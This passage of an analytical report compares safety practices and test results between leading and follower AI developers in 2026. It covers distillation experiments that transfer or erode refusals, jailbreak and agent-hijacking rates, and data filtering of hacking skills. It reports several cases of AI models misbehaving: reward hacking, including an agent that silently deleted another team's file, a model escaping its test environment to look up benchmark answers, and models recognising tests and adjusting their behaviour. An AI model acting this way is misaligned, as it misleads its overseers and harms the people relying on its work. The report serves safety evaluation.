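Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a teacher can pass a preference to a student even if the two did not start as the same model. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how often a student favoured that animal more than any of the control students did. This happened in 97% of runs with Pythia models when teacher and student started as the same model, and in 14% when their designs differed. Among the successful runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

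Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, and occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Customers of closed models usually don't get these probabilities. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's weights. This contradicts the view that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights.

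Most of their models had only 160 million weights, and a favourite animal has little to do with safety. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to what a follower does. They made two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing and one less willing to risk harm to people to reach a goal. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and they kept only the questions that both had answered correctly. They then trained three students of 7 to 8 billion weights, none of which shared the teacher's base model.

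In new scenarios, the Qwen 2.5 7B student of the cautious teacher avoided harm 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the other teacher's student. For Granite 4.1 8B, a model from IBM, the figures were 52% and 28%. The difference remained when another model rewrote the answers. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent pattern.

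*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) sums up the dispute similarly, saying that the effect is strongest when models share a base model, but that there is decent evidence it can also occur between different base models. A follower might therefore pick up some of a leader's caution by training on the leader's ordinary answers, but it can't rely on them to transfer the leader's refusals.

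### Harder to copy, or left out of the data

Most of the failures occurred because the students were not deliberately taught to refuse. Jahan and Sun's student and those of Budathoki and colleagues were trained on harmless tasks, and some of the damage would have occurred even without a teacher. Refusing is not hard to learn, since SafeSteer improved it with 100 prompts.

The o1-mini experiment is the best evidence that something more is involved, because its students had thousands of refusals to learn from and still became less safe. A plain refusal contains little information about why the teacher refused, and a careful answer to a borderline question can easily mislead a student. A teacher's judgement about which requests to refuse is therefore probably harder to copy than its refusals. But results improved after Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers, which suggests that the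 choice of data was a large part of the problem.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same code and reasoning, and add the teacher's plain refusals to one copy's data. If only that copy stayed safe, leaving out refusals would be the main cause of the loss of safe behaviour. None of these studies made that comparison with a model near the frontier.

Developers are also more likely to notice lost ability than lost safety, because they routinely test a new student model's mathematics and programming but may not test whether it still refuses harmful requests. Kini and colleagues examined six areas, including safety, privacy and bias, and found that the technical reports for Qwen3 and s1 covered none of them.

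The largest student in these experiments had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 200 times as many. Larger models may keep their refusals better, and their developers can add safety training after distillation. Tang and Yen did this by training two Granite students on pairs of better and worse answers, and both became much more cautious. But the student of the risk-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often, 66% of the time compared with 73% for the student of the unaltered teacher.

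## Whether follower developers adopt safety techniques

A follower whose model stops refusing harmful requests after distillation can retrain it to refuse them, and add filters and tests. Much of the knowledge this requires is public. Companies hide their capability methods because rivals could profit from them, but they lose little if a competitor's model also refuses to help build a weapon. If lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, safety techniques should spread faster than capabilities.

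### What a follower needs for each technique

Safety training consists largely of choosing data. A developer can add examples of refusals to post-training or leave dangerous material out of training. Papers describe such methods in enough detail for others to reuse them, and some methods require little data (SafeSteer needed only 100 prompts). Deciding which requests to refuse takes more judgement, and the experiment with o1-mini's refusals suggests that a follower can't get that judgement just by copying a leader's answers.

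Safety tests can spread easily too. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, ran a version of one of Anthropic's tests on several Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. But testers often keep their questions secret, so a follower can find out what a test measures without being able to practise for it.

Filters run outside a model, so adding them doesn't require changing its weights. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes cybersecurity requests for Claude Opus 5.5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A follower could build a similar system or download part of one. For example, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. However, AISI points out that filters, monitoring and bans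 on abusive users all depend on controlling access to the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

Organisational practices, such as testing a model before release or giving selected partners early access, involve few secrets but take staff and time. In 2025 they varied widely between companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so one company could publish the weights of a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. Meta had just released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a policy on moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities.

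### How followers' models did in safety tests

In the best-known comparison, from September 2025, CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

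The government had asked CAISI to assess "adversary AI", and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary praising American dominance. This is a reason to be cautious about the framing, but it could hardly produce a gap as large as 94% versus 8%.

CAISI's assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was more mixed. The testers wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. They also gave it ten tasks that required developing a working attack over up to 300 steps, with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

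The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a starker result from the French safety organisation SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. This seems to contradict CAISI's first result, but the difference probably lies in the requests. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious questions but did not refuse dangerous technical tasks whose purpose was unstated.

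Refusing more security requests can make a model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Still, most of the leading developers' safeguards are meant to distinguish defenders from attackers, but GLM-5.2's weights come with nothing comparable.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any filters. This is the right comparison for judging how easily someone could misuse each model, but it is less useful for judging how well Zhipu trains its models to refuse, because part of the American models' advantage came from filters.

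Neo Research found that a jailbreak made public three years earlier worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All three companies are Chinese and had the same time to prepare, so nationality alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's vulnerability. Closed models from large American companies have weaknesses too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies can repair these models because they still control them.

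### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a follower giving up some capability for safety. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its practice environments. It removed both before training the version it released, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

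Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained on the full data. Each had three attempts at breaking into software such as the Linux kernel, using recently disclosed flaws. The full-data version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. On the same test, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

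The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 0.17

A model that solves four-fifths of such tasks is still very good at hacking, probably because ordinary programming skill carries over. But removing the security data did put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which it would have beaten with the full data.

That fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the company can keep releasing models that are better at hacking, as long as another developer's closed model has already reached the same level. The rule limits how much one release adds to the danger,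 but it doesn't stop the danger from growing as the frontier advances.

The comparison is still useful because other developers can learn from it where to look for unwanted skills and roughly how much to expect from removing the data. In this case the safety method came from a follower, and leaders could copy it.

### Which models cheat

Safety also covers how an agent behaves when its user has asked for nothing harmful. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

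The table shows how often models cheated across 25 such scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
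| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, names the open-weight developers. Nvidia is American, and the two worst models are closed and American, so neither country nor openness explains the order. Capability doesn't explain it either, because Google's models are close to the frontier, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any open-weight model on the list. In separate tests, AISI found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, according to the security news site CyberScoop. AISI's researchers think the tendency to cheat comes from developers' training techniques.

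The developer seems to matter, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But one company's models can also differ a lot, as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did. The order among the best models is unreliable because the estimates are uncertain. Opus 5.5's true cheating rate, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Results on one kind of safety don't predict results on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly. But on requests for help with chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks.

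### No lag in months

No evaluator seems to have published a lag for safety comparable to AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking. It could be defined the same way, as the time between when a leader's model first resists a given set of attacks and when a follower's model resists them equally well. Someone could try to calculate it from Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, which have been run on 54 models.

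A lag in safety would be harder to interpret than a lag in capability. A model released in 2025 may fail against attacks invented in 2026, even though it resisted every attack known at its release. Leading developers also change their filters without releasing a new model, so there is no clear date from which to measure the lag. Safety can also get worse from one version to the next, whereas the capability frontier by definition never falls.

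Models may also recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Neo Research measured how often each model did this in fictional scenarios that threatened its goals or continued operation. The rate was nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the same thing happens in other safety tests, those tests may overstate the safety of the leaders' models most.

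The spread of organisational practices can at least be measured by comparing dates. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. The practice therefore took about four months to spread, no longer than the capability that prompted it.

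Zhipu copied only part of this approach, though. After the two weeks, it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking and have set no date for ending that requirement.

### Know-how, incentives or open weights

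Lack of know-how explains some of the results. Cheating annoys paying customers, so Zhipu and Moonshot have good reason to reduce it, but their models still cheat far more than the best American ones. They may not yet know how to run large-scale reinforcement learning without teaching a model to exploit its graders. They may also not know how to train a model to recognise an attack that looks like routine technical work, which is much harder than getting it to refuse an openly malicious question. But Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of all, even though Google has as much expertise as anyone, so know-how helps only if a company applies it to every model.

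For refusals, incentives look more important. Chinese companies must pass a content security assessment before launching a model to the public. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write answers on sensitive subjects that would pass the censors. A company that can control its model's answers about politics could probably also make it refuse more biology questions if it had to.

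Zhipu's GLM-5.2 offers a rough test of this explanation, because hijacking harms the customer who runs an agent, while help with a cyberattack harms somebody else. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. On cyberattacks, it refused most openly malicious requests but none of the tasks that involved building an attack. These results roughly fit the explanation, but they come from only one model, and Nvidia's poor result against hidden instructions shows that a commercial motive isn't always enough.

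Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, also points to priorities, saying that Western companies such as Anthropic have invested heavily in alignment research while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability benchmarks. American rules don't put much more pressure on open-weight developers, since the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has so far reportedly not covered open models.

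The third explanation is that followers tend to release weights, and safeguards in published weights don't last. Whoever downloads a model can remove its refusals and run it without a filter. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident, as happened in the distillation experiments.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared the dangerous abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with size, because larger models have more dangerous knowledge that they would otherwise refuse to share. As open-weight models approach the frontier, removing their refusals therefore exposes more of this knowledge.

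Open weights also weaken the incentive to build safeguards, because a company that expects people to strip out its refusals has less reason to spend months improving them. Leaving data out of training, as Moonshot did, is more durable because removing refusals can't restore a skill the model never learned, though someone with suitable data and enough compute could still teach it. But open weights don't explain why Grok 4.7 cheats in half its runs, or why Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted a jailbreak that DeepSeek V4 Pro did not.

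### Whether only careful developers adopt safety research

Some advocates of regulation argue that, without rules requiring developers to use new safeguards, good safety research could backfire by making it more likely that the leading developer is a reckless one. They reason that safeguards take money and time, so careful developers who adopt them fall behind reckless ones who don't. On this view, the gap then widens because better models attract more investment and speed up their owners' research.

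The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit the middle part of that argument very well. OpenAI and Anthropic had the models that cheated least and also the most capable models, so their safety work evidently hasn't made them lose the lead. They may be able to do this work because they lead, in which case a closer race could still pressure them to do less of it.

Adoption also depends heavily on the technique. An agent that doesn't cheat is a better product, so even a careless company has a reason to adopt methods that prevent cheating. Refusals and access rules turn paying customers away and mostly protect outsiders, so the argument that followers won't adopt safety techniques is much stronger for these.

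Developers can also become more careful. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June, but two months later it was testing GLM-5.3 with outside partners before publishing the weights. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's data after K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Neither step held its developer back much. Zhipu's two-week delay was about a tenth of the usual lag, and K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test.

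Research and regulation are also less separate than the argument assumes, because a government can require only safeguards that somebody has shown to work. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot announced its data filtering about a week later. The filtering must have begun before China published the draft, but if the rules take effect and cover published weights, other Chinese developers would have a legal reason to filter their data too.
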